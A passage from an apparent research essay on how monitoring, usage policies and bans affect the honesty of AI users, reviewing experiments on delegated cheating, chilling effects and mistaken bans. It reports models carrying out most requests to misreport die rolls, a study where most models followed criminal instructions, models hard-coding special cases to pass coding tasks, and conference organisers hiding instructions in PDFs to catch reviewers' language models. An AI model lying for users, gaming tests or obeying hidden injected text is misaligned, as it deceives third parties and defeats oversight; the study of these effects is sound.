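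Sending flags to the customer also works only if the customer is not the culprit. This weakness is smaller than it seems, because Anthropic is partly worried about criminals who steal a company's login details, and a company whose details were stolen wants to know.

Anthropic says it developed the new scheme with more than 100 customers and talked to a quarter of the Fortune 100. Research on procedural justice suggests that people accept rules more readily when they have had a say in them. Large companies had that say, but individual subscribers, who can appeal against decisions, had no comparable part in designing the rules. OpenAI's new system doesn't cover individual users on the Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

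### Contractors who read chats

Some of the people who read users' conversations are there to improve the model rather than to catch rule-breaking. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* on September 14 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Part of their job was to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admitted that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

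Contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said that users shared private information, including their real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

A person deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a miscarriage or a drug habit may care only that a stranger could read the question, even though these contractors aren't checking for violations and users don't lose accounts because a contractor disliked the chatbot's answer. In Europe, the company that collects the data is legally required to tell users, as the EU's top court ruled in 2025, according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

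Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. If users know just as little about safety review, that limits both the benefits and the harms of monitoring, because people can't fear or resent a reviewer they have never heard of. The company may still catch users who break the rules, but monitoring won't affect what users choose to do until they learn about it from a news story or a suspended account.

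### What users say and what they type

Well before these stories appeared, Americans were suspicious of how AI companies would use their data. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of those who had heard of AI expected companies to use the information they collect in ways that would make people uncomfortable.

Their behaviour looks much less guarded. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let researchers record their chats. Personal information turned up in 48% of the translation tasks and 16% of the code-editing ones, often because people had pasted in a whole document. Some chats discussed sexual preferences and drug use. Users didn't have to give their names, though, and people who mind being recorded would probably not have signed up.

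Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 chatbot users for *"It's a Fair Game"*. The users constantly weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, and often misunderstood what happened to their data. The chatbots' humanlike manner encouraged them to reveal more. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is, but the interviews do suggest why people who worry about privacy still disclose personal information. Someone who wants advice about a medical test, for example, will get a useless answer if she leaves out the result to protect her privacy.

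Neither study shows what people leave out of their chats. Chats alone can't show a chilling effect, so a researcher has to compare what people ask before and after they learn about the monitoring.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began to report how much internet activity the US National Security Agency could collect, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an agency contractor. Most people learned of the monitoring at about the same time, so researchers could look for a sudden change in behaviour.

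Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. Monthly views had risen from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the Snowden leaks. Within two months of the leaks they had fallen back to 2.2 million, a drop of more than a quarter. Articles about US security agencies, which readers had less reason to think risky, lost much less traffic.

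The size of that fall depends on the starting point. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to articles about terrorism, and some of the later fall may be that interest fading. But views then dropped below 2.0 million and were still under 2.5 million 14 months after the leaks, so fading interest is a weaker explanation for the following year than for the first two months.

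In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and searches for the riskier terms fell after the Snowden leaks. The drop was small, about two points on Google's 100-point index in an early version of the study. The index measures a term's share of all searches, so it can fall because people search more for other things. Comparing risky terms with harmless ones only partly corrects for this.

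Both studies suggest that people avoided lawful reading because they feared surveillance. Neither measured wrongdoing, so neither shows whether the leaks also deterred anyone planning an attack. A study of AI users that counted only sensitive questions would have the same problem, since a drop in questions about explosives could mean that fewer would-be bombers were asking or that fewer chemistry students were.

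AI users may have more to fear than Wikipedia's readers did. A reader of the al-Qaeda article left a single page view, while a ChatGPT user may have typed out their thoughts over months under a registered account, and OpenAI has said publicly that it sometimes goes to the police. But it is easier to believe that an intelligence agency would be interested in what someone reads than that an AI company would.

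### The missing experiment

No one has published an experiment on AI systems like those with Twitter prompts and Facebook deletions. Such an experiment would have to make some users more aware of monitoring, or more likely to be penalized, and then measure misuse both where the company checks and where it doesn't.

The companies could test how users respond without much difficulty. OpenAI could give the automatic chat endings to a random half of adult accounts first and compare how often the two groups later tried to get help with violence. It could also copy the Facebook study and compare users just above the threshold for a pause with users just below it.

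Neither comparison would show whether someone who stopped had moved to another company's chatbot or had only learned which phrases to avoid. To find out whether monitoring had changed anyone's honesty, researchers would need to give the same people a chance to cheat somewhere else, as the actor with the banknote did in Lyon.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months on violence and how well its safeguards work. The first should appear in early 2027 and cover July to December 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of banned accounts or automatically ended chats. Even if it did, an increase in either number could mean that more people were breaking the rules or that OpenAI had become better at catching them.

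## Are people less honest when they work through an AI system?

People are sometimes less honest when they work through an AI system. They cheat much more when they can give a machine a vague goal and leave the lying to it. When they have to ask for a lie in plain words, they request about as much cheating from machines as from other people. This matters for usage policies because AI companies can't check everything and depend partly on users not wanting to break the rules.

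Researchers have also tested whether people obey requests not to use AI. Most do, but a substantial minority don't, even after agreeing to a ban.

### Cheating without saying so

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a version of the die-roll task with 597 Americans. Everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting therefore earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program do it and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

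| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each number from one to six | 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

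A second study had 801 participants, 596 of whom could choose whether to use the program. Those who chose to use it were about as honest as the people in the first study who were required to use it.

Köbis and colleagues think the cause is plausible deniability, because a participant who uses the dial can deny having asked for lies. To cheat with rules, he has to specify that a two should become a six. With the dial, he only has to ask for more profit, and the program selects which rolls to change. The dial therefore makes cheating feel less wrong without changing the risk of being caught. He probably knew what he would get, though. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were right.

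The 15% figure overstates how much the dial changed people's honesty, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and a participant who turned it at random would have landed on that position 14% of the time. But random choice can't explain the whole result. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, at least twice the share that random turning would produce. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of the share of honest people.

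Participants may also have reasonably thought they were allowed to choose "maximize profit" because the researchers had put that setting on the dial. To separate this explanation from deniability, researchers could tell participants that every setting except "maximize accuracy" produces false reports. If most people still chose profit, deniability would not be the reason.

Deniability also doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules for the program, a drop Köbis and colleagues had not expected. A person who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, though only once instead of on every roll. About half of people chose to use the program whichever method was on offer, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the instructions were vaguer. People therefore don't seem to have been seeking deniability.

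Many uses of AI resemble the dial. A shop owner who tells an AI agent to improve his online ratings has not asked for fake reviews. If the agent writes some, he can tell himself that he didn't know, and a misuse classifier that checked only his request would not flag it. He might feel more bound by a rule against fake reviews if the agent first asked him whether every review had to come from a real customer.

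### Asking in plain words

People usually instruct chatbots in sentences, so Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions for both a chatbot and a human assistant. Participants reported that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, the same share as when people gave rules. They did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more than the human, and raters who didn't know which assistant an instruction was for saw no difference either.

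Each participant wrote both sets of instructions, so some may have reused their wording, which would hide a difference. There was a small difference in a second task, about tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human assistants to declare 85.0%.

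In a supplementary experiment, people chose an assistant based on its past die-roll reports instead of writing to it. They preferred dishonest assistants, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. People don't have to put the lie into words when they choose an assistant by its record or set a dial.

The larger difference was in how often the assistants carried out requests to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as human assistants in the die-roll task and paid them a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. They carried out 42% of the requests for maximum cheating, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%.

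If 100 people ask an assistant to report every die roll as a six, human assistants comply with 42 of the requests and GPT-4 with 93. Cheating more than doubles even though the people giving the instructions are no less honest. A human assistant's conscience can stop a request that the user's own conscience did not, and a machine lacks that second check. The gap may be smaller in a real office, because the human assistants were strangers with a few cents at stake, and an employee may find it harder to refuse a manager.

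### Prohibitions aimed at the model

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a message could stop AI models from carrying out requests to cheat. Without a message, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for maximum cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. The researchers tried a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

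GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with every message the researchers tried. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the request. In the tax task, other messages at the end of the request also worked on every model but Llama. The general reminder would be easiest for a company to use because it fits any task, but it was less effective than a ban written for one task.

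The researchers added these messages to instructions that participants had already written, so the experiment can't show whether users would ask for less cheating if they saw the ban themselves.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. Other tests have found large differences between models. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, and 12 of them followed criminal instructions at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, although it had complied with nearly every request to lie about die rolls. So a model that refuses to cover up a violent crime may still help with a small lie.

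*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on coding tasks, where cheating usually meant writing a special case into the code. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.5 always did. The study didn't test whether models obey dishonest users, but the models differed so much that the compliance rates Köbis and colleagues found may be very different from those of any particular current model.

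### Lying to a machine or to a person

In the die-roll experiments, the machine made the false report, but people often have to make statements to a machine themselves, for example when a chatbot asks whether they are a nurse. Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal found that people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. They also found that dishonest people preferred to deal with machines. A survey of more than 90 experiments, cited in the same paper, found that people tend to behave more selfishly when computer players are present.

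Dishonest people's preference for machines in Cohn and colleagues' study seems to conflict with Köbis and colleagues' second study. If dishonest people had chosen the program more often, its users should have been less honest than people who had no choice, and they weren't. But everyone in that study reported to a computer, even those who didn't use the program, while Cohn and colleagues' participants could avoid a person by choosing the machine. Dishonest people may care more about whether a person hears the lie than about whether they tell it themselves.

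If people are less honest with software than with a person, a usage policy that relies on what users say about themselves is weakest when software asks the questions. A company that offers access to sensitive features through either an automated form or an interview should expect dishonest applicants to choose the form.

People may also mind monitoring less when a machine does it. Reddit users complied slightly more with bots than with human moderators, though the bots had easier cases, and players in Schnedler and Vadovic's game objected less to a required minimum gift when it might have been aimed at a computer player. Neither study directly compared human and automated monitoring of the same behaviour. If people feel less insulted and less ashamed in front of software, automated monitoring would crowd out less honesty than a human supervisor but would have to rely more on the threat of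 a penalty.

### Asking crowd workers not to use AI

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* compares requests not to use AI with technical obstacles to using it. The researchers paid 720 people on the study-recruitment site Prolific to summarise a scientific abstract, a laborious task that a chatbot can do easily. Some workers got no request about AI, some were asked directly not to use it, and some got only an indirect request to use their own words. Separately, some saw the abstract as ordinary text, some as an image, and some on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

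The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written summaries and used it to estimate how many workers had used AI. The estimate was 27.6% when nothing discouraged them, and 15.9% when they got the direct request and saw the abstract as an image. The direct request and the two obstacles each reduced AI use significantly. The indirect request lowered it by about two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

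The indirect request may have failed because it left room for excuses. A worker who lightly edits a chatbot's summary can tell himself that the words are now his own, but not that he didn't use AI. Köbis and colleagues found the same weakness in vague instructions to machines, which suggests that a rule should name the behaviour it forbids.

The direct request also affected honest workers. People who got it kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, even in summaries that looked human-written. The researchers think these workers became reluctant to reuse the abstract's phrases, although nobody had told them not to, which would be a small chilling effect.

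Of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it in a survey straight afterwards. The researchers warn that stricter measures may make people less willing to admit using AI, just as typing a pledge seemed to make Indian crowd workers less willing to admit cheating.

Technical obstacles also stop working as AI improves. OpenAI updated ChatGPT to accept images while the study was being written up, so a worker today could upload a picture of the abstract. A request doesn't become outdated in this way, but it works only on people willing to obey it.

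### Reviewers who agreed to a ban

The best evidence on whether people keep a promise not to use AI comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers. For 2026, ICML had two policies for reviewers. One banned any use of language models, the systems behind chatbots. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the looser policy.

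The organisers then tested whether reviewers had kept to it. They hid instructions in the PDF of each paper that a person would not see but a language model would read. These told the model to include two particular phrases in its review, so a reviewer who pasted in the model's answer would submit the phrases too. The organisers picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer had almost no chance of writing both.

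*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conference caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of its reviews, breaking its policy on LLM use. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues, who helped run the conference, admit that the detection method may catch only careless people who copy a model's answer directly. The method had also been public for almost the whole review period.

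The real number was probably much higher. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference had dealt with the people it caught. Of the 732 respondents who had been under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model, while the hidden phrases had caught about 4.5% of all reviewers under the ban. Only about one reviewer in 14 answered the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

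Even under the looser policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted doing something it prohibited, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Similar behaviour seems common in ordinary jobs. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy.

Even so, the ban reduced AI use. The organisers randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 48.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those written under the looser policy. The program makes mistakes, but it should make them in both groups, so the gap is more reliable than either figure.

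Reviewers who had asked for the ban followed it better than those who had accepted either policy and ended up under it. The program classed 59.0% of the first group's reviews as human-written, compared with 47.4% of the second group's. People who ask for a ban on AI probably dislike using it anyway, so this doesn't show that choosing a rule makes people follow it.

Many of the reviewers who broke the rules blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about where the line was. Among reviewers who had not used a language model and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Others said that authors deserved the judgement of someone who had read their paper. Some may also have complied out of fear, since ICML had warned that it might reject the papers of reviewers who broke their policy, and we can't tell from the study how much was fear and how much was conscience.

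Some respondents argued that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Honest reviewers do give up a way to save time, since 76.3% of reviewers who used a language model said it saved them time. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, tries to avoid relying on a ban. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited use of AI, but anyone who uses a language model to write or edit a review must disclose it and also submit their own original assessment. This gives honest reviewers some of the benefit of AI, but reviewers who want to skip the original assessment can simply not disclose their AI use. Most of the crowd workers with clear signs of AI use did not disclose it.

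## Where does the comparison with students and employees break down?

The comparison breaks down most clearly for dangerous misuse. Cheating on exams and expense claims is common and usually does little harm each time. Very few AI users try to build a weapon or run a large fraud, but one of them can do enormous harm. For everyday rule-breaking, some differences between AI users and students or employees make crowding out more likely, and others make it less likely. The comparison holds best when an employer or university monitors how its own employees or students use AI.

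### Distance from the company

A student knows the lecturer who set the exam, and an employee may see her manager every day. Most AI users have never met anyone from the company that runs their chatbot. By Frey's reasoning, users should therefore take monitoring less personally, so it is less likely to crowd out honesty through distrust.

Distance also leaves less goodwill to rely on. Some employees report their expenses honestly because they like the firm, but few people feel that way about a software subscription. Users who behave well without monitoring probably do so because they don't want to hurt anyone. Someone who won't write fake reviews because they mislead shoppers has the same reason to refuse whether or not a company scans the chat.

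Ticket inspections in Lyon seem to have made passengers less honest, even though the transport company, like an AI company, was remote from them. But passengers deal with an inspector face to face, while most AI users never notice a misuse classifier.

### Reading what people confide

Exam supervisors watch students do something the university asked them to do, whereas an AI company's software may read things the user has told nobody else. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

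*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support as a cheaper and easier alternative to therapy. One participant liked the chatbot's neutrality because some of her therapists had "brought their own baggage" to sessions. A warning in the middle of such a conversation could feel much more personal than a ticket inspection.

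Monitoring is therefore more likely to cause resentment among AI users than in an exam hall, but that resentment may lead to silence more often than to cheating. Someone who is upset that strangers could read about her depression has a reason to stop mentioning it, but no new reason to commit fraud.

Tran and colleagues also tested what makes people object. Each participant read 30 short scenarios, with randomly varied details, in which their ChatGPT conversations went to someone else. People found the sharing more acceptable when they had consented to it, or when the conversations were first made anonymous or stripped of personal details. It made no detectable difference whether a hospital or a technology company received them, or whether the purpose was fighting terrorism or personalising adverts.

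This is surprising because people in laboratory games accepted control more easily when they could see a good reason for it. If the result applies to enforcement, AI companies would gain more from limiting what reviewers can see than from explaining why they monitor. But it may not apply, because participants may have stopped noticing the details after many similar scenarios, and none of the scenarios involved losing an account.

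### A tool that can refuse

A chatbot can refuse a request, whereas an exam paper can't stop a student from copying. When the chatbot refuses, the company doesn't have to rely on the user's honesty or fear of getting caught.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. A classifier detects these questions and sends them to a less capable model. An August update cut the number of diverted requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The classifier still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model isn't yet suitable for professional biology research.

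Like ChatGPT's limits on detail about past mass attacks, these blocks apply to everyone, so they are less likely to crowd out honesty by signaling distrust. But they can seem arbitrary, because text that a user never typed can trigger one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers also check files, search results and Claude's stored memory. Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again. That is sensible for a student with a harmless question, but it gets honest people used to rewording requests until they get through, as attackers do.

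Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including biology ones, even if the block comes before any answer. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Unlike the day-care centres' fine, the charge is unlikely to be seen as a price, because paying it doesn't buy the forbidden answer. An honest biologist whose request is blocked also pays, and may reasonably resent it.

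A chatbot's refusals do little to prevent ordinary dishonesty, because dishonest requests often look innocent. A request for an essay on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether or not a student plans to submit it. Universities still depend on students' honesty in such cases, so the evidence about exams and pledges remains relevant.

### Rules that users have never read

Exam supervisors can read the rules aloud, but AI users accept long documents that few people read. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were spread across 21 documents. The terms make users responsible for whether the model's output meets the provider's standards, although users have no control over how the model works and can lose their accounts if the output falls short. The providers promise 30 days'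 notice before changing the terms but can change the service without notice.

Some rules would surprise even people who read them. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, October 2026) reported that a new Anthropic policy targets people who repeatedly abuse Claude. Someone who regularly swears at Claude, as he might swear at a printer, may not know that he could lose his account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. People can therefore break the rules without being dishonest.

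People who don't know a rule can't be dishonest about it, so monitoring has no honesty to crowd out, and telling them the rule may be enough. But users who first learn of a rule when they lose an account are likely to think the company unfair, and Britain's poll tax suggests people may keep breaking rules they reject. Users' ignorance of the rules therefore makes crowding out less likely if the company explains before it punishes, and more likely if it doesn't.

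### Switching to another service

Students who dislike proctors can't take the exam somewhere else, and employees who dislike cameras have to find another job. An AI user can open an account with another company in minutes, or run a downloadable model on their own computer, where no provider can monitor them. The most resentful users may leave, so a company's records can miss them and make crowding out look less common than it is, as a social media platform's records can.

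Most of the evidence about users leaving monitored AI services concerns privacy rather than misuse. Tran and colleagues cite studies of organisations in medicine, journalism and fact-checking that adopted open models to avoid exposing confidential data.

A banned user can also lose more than the chatbot. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, describes a developer who lost his Google account in November while trying to use Antigravity, one of Google's AI products. Other developers began to ask whether it was safe to use Gemini on their main accounts, since a suspended Google account can also lock people out of their email, photos and files. Google said its anti-hijacking system had made a mistake unrelated to AI use, and that people who misuse Gemini lose only Gemini, and only after a warning. The fear of a larger loss is a stronger deterrent, but it also affects people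 who have done nothing wrong.

Switching may matter least for the most dangerous uses. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities that aren't available anywhere else. As long as that is true, someone who wants those abilities has to use a monitored service or do without them.

### Common cheating and rare disasters

Crowding out affects people who are close to breaking a rule. Many students are close to cheating, so some could start if it bothered them slightly less. Very few AI users are close to making a weapon, and annoyance at a classifier is unlikely to lead them to try. Even so, if it led one in a million to try, that would be 100 people among 100 million users.

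A single group can also do a lot of damage. Sophia (2026) describes in a Reuters report a cluster of ChatGPT accounts behind a fake dating service for Indonesian men. OpenAI said the service had likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The people running it had already decided to steal, so in cases like this it makes little difference whether monitoring weakens or strengthens the average user's honesty.

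The company's response after it detects someone may matter more. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town that was the site of a mass shooting. OpenAI had banned an account in June but had not told the police about it.

Suppose monitoring annoys a million users into submitting chatbot essays as their own work, but also stops ten people from making a weapon. Researchers who measured only average honesty would conclude that the monitoring had failed, although most people would think it worthwhile. The average can also make harmful monitoring look successful. If monitoring halved essay cheating but drove those ten people to an unmonitored model, users would look more honest even though the world had become more dangerous.

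### False flags among 100 million users

Rarity also raises the share of accusations that are false. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 1,000 of them intend serious harm. Its classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in 100 is dangerous.

If a university used the same classifier on 1,000 students, 100 of whom had cheated, it would catch 99 cheats and wrongly flag about one honest student. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but dangerous users are much rarer on the service than cheats are in the class.

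Human review makes the problem manageable. At ten minutes each, checking the flags would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people. But if reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, the company would punish about 1,000 innocent people, roughly one for every dangerous user it caught. Mistakes are likely because, as OpenAI points out, people also discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts.

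False flags also weaken deterrence, because people who obey the rules may face the penalty too. If the chance of that is q, the gain from obeying is smaller, and a person breaks the rule when

g − (p − q)s > m.

In the illustration, p is 0.99 and q is 0.001 even without human review, so deterrence barely changes. The harm falls on the honest people the company wrongly flags, who have more reason than anyone else to resent the monitoring.

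The published error rates are per request, not per person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that an earlier classifier refused 0.38% of real traffic, a rate high enough to limit its use, and that the newer version refuses 0.05%. Some of those refusals are correct, but many probably aren't, since nearly all traffic is presumably innocent.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sent 1,000 requests a year would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were random, compared with 98% at the older rate. In practice, refusals fall mostly on people whose work sounds dangerous, so a virologist may get dozens while a poet gets none.

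Companies publish less about mistaken bans. The table shows Anthropic's figures. The latest come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the earliest from its *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, a No AI Lockout campaign page that repeats Anthropic's numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
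|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Roughly 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both periods, so a greater readiness to appeal doesn't explain the change. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

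The success rate of appeals can't be treated as the error rate for all bans, because few people appeal. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, Anthropic would have made 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If mistakes were as common among users who didn't appeal as among those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but some of them may have given up or lost. The total number of bans also includes accounts banned for reasons other than misuse, such as being from unsupported regions, and one person can hold many accounts.

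OpenAI's figures are harder to find. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* contains no totals for bans or appeals. Those are in separate data files that cover only the European Union, where OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, so a reader can't tell how many people lost access. On the company's forum, a reply to rvarella in *Account Deactivated* confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but gave no number. Rijo notes that OpenAI has also not promised to publish error rates for the system that guesses which users are under 18.

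### The case for employers and universities

Most of these differences shrink when an employer or a university monitors its own members' AI use. Staff know the managers who chose the monitoring and can take it personally. Rule-breaking is common and mostly minor, so average honesty matters again and a smaller share of accusations are false. People can't leave without changing jobs or dropping out. The institution also suffers if monitoring makes people less honest elsewhere, for example on timesheets or in coursework. Using a chatbot in an exam is a form of exam cheating, so the research on exams applies almost directly.

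Members of an institution are also more likely to know its rules than AI users are to know a usage policy. In a survey at an American college, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 79.3% of students said they understood when they could use AI in class, while 19.0% found the policies unclear. Some thought blanket bans unfair because students who obey them fall behind those who use AI secretly. Credible enforcement might reassure these students and so reinforce their honesty.

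People may understand the rules less well than they think. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) tested how freelancers interpreted their clients' AI policies. Freelancers often thought they could use AI more than the policy allowed when a client banned it or limited it to minor tasks, and less than the policy allowed when a client encouraged it. Those who had already worked under an explicit AI policy read new ones more accurately. An employer that punished every breach would therefore punish some honest mistakes, as an AI company does. But an employer can train its staff in a way that an AI company can't train millions of strangers.

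The case is weakest for work done outside a supervised room, because staff and students can also use other AI tools on their phones. The college in the survey gives its students free access to Microsoft Copilot. If it began to monitor those accounts, both students with something to hide and honest students who wanted privacy could switch to their own ChatGPT accounts. The problem is worse for an employer, because staff who resent monitoring of the official tool may paste confidential documents into personal accounts that the employer can't see.

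## Which findings can guide usage policies and monitoring for AI users?

The findings that apply best to AI users are about showing people a specific rule just before they might break it, and responding quickly when they do. The evidence that monitoring damages honesty applies less well. Here, advice counts as well supported if field experiments in similar settings agree on it, plausible if the evidence is indirect or comes from quite different settings, and speculative if it depends on a theory or a single weak study.

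### Pledges, rules and warnings

There is good evidence that providers shouldn't rely on a pledge at sign-up. Typing a promise cut cheating by only about four percentage points among online exam takers and crowd workers, and more than a fifth of surveyed conference reviewers under an AI ban said they had used AI anyway. A pledge might also make people think everyone else cheats, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one German university, and applying it to AI users is speculative.

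A promise may influence behaviour more when it comes from a known customer with something to lose. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to sign detailed attestations and to report any misuse of their access within 24 hours. But crowd workers who typed a pledge and then cheated were less willing to admit it, and a laboratory that reports a breach gives OpenAI grounds to end its access without a refund. OpenAI might receive more reports if it promised leniency to customers who report promptly, though this is speculative.

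The best time to show a rule is just before someone might break it. Experiments with pinned rules on Reddit and prompts on Twitter support this well for ordinary rule-breaking, as do online exams in which a warning roughly halved cheating. The message should name the forbidden behaviour, since crowd workers ignored a vague request to use their own words. An AI agent about to post product reviews could ask the user whether each one came from a real customer.

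Warnings have drawbacks, though. Twitter users paid less attention to the prompt the more often they saw it, and crowd workers who saw a warning were more likely to abandon the task. Providers should therefore save warnings for requests that come close to breaking a rule. A warning may do little to stop someone who has already decided to build a weapon, and nobody has tested warnings on such people.

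### How visible monitoring should be

Monitoring can't deter users who don't know about it. Even a general announcement may not be enough, because students cheated much less once told that they had been caught, but hardly less when told only that they could be caught. Good evidence supports telling users when a provider has flagged them for ordinary misuse.

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page safety document for Claude Fable 5 that the system would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Someone building a language model could get a weaker answer without knowing why. AI researchers protested, and the day after the release Anthropic said it would make the downgrades visible and give developers a reason for each refusal.

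*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can target fewer requests and make fewer mistakes. The trade-off is real, but a hidden safeguard deters nobody. Users it wrongly downgrades also can't complain, so the company may overestimate the safeguard's accuracy.

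A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a safeguard has acted and which category of rule it enforces, without revealing what triggered it. Workers' attitudes were better when employers monitored them openly, so this approach is plausible. The notice should appear only when relevant. Wikipedia readers seem to have avoided lawful articles after the Snowden leaks, and a banner about human reviewers above every conversation about depression could similarly discourage users from discussing it.

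### Explanations, appeals and published figures

A refusal or ban should come with a short explanation of the rule and what the person can do next. This recommendation is plausible, mainly because Facebook users who were told about the rules after a removal had fewer posts removed later. When Fable passes a blocked request to another model, Anthropic shows the user a notice, labels the reply with the model that wrote it, and lets the user report mistakes.

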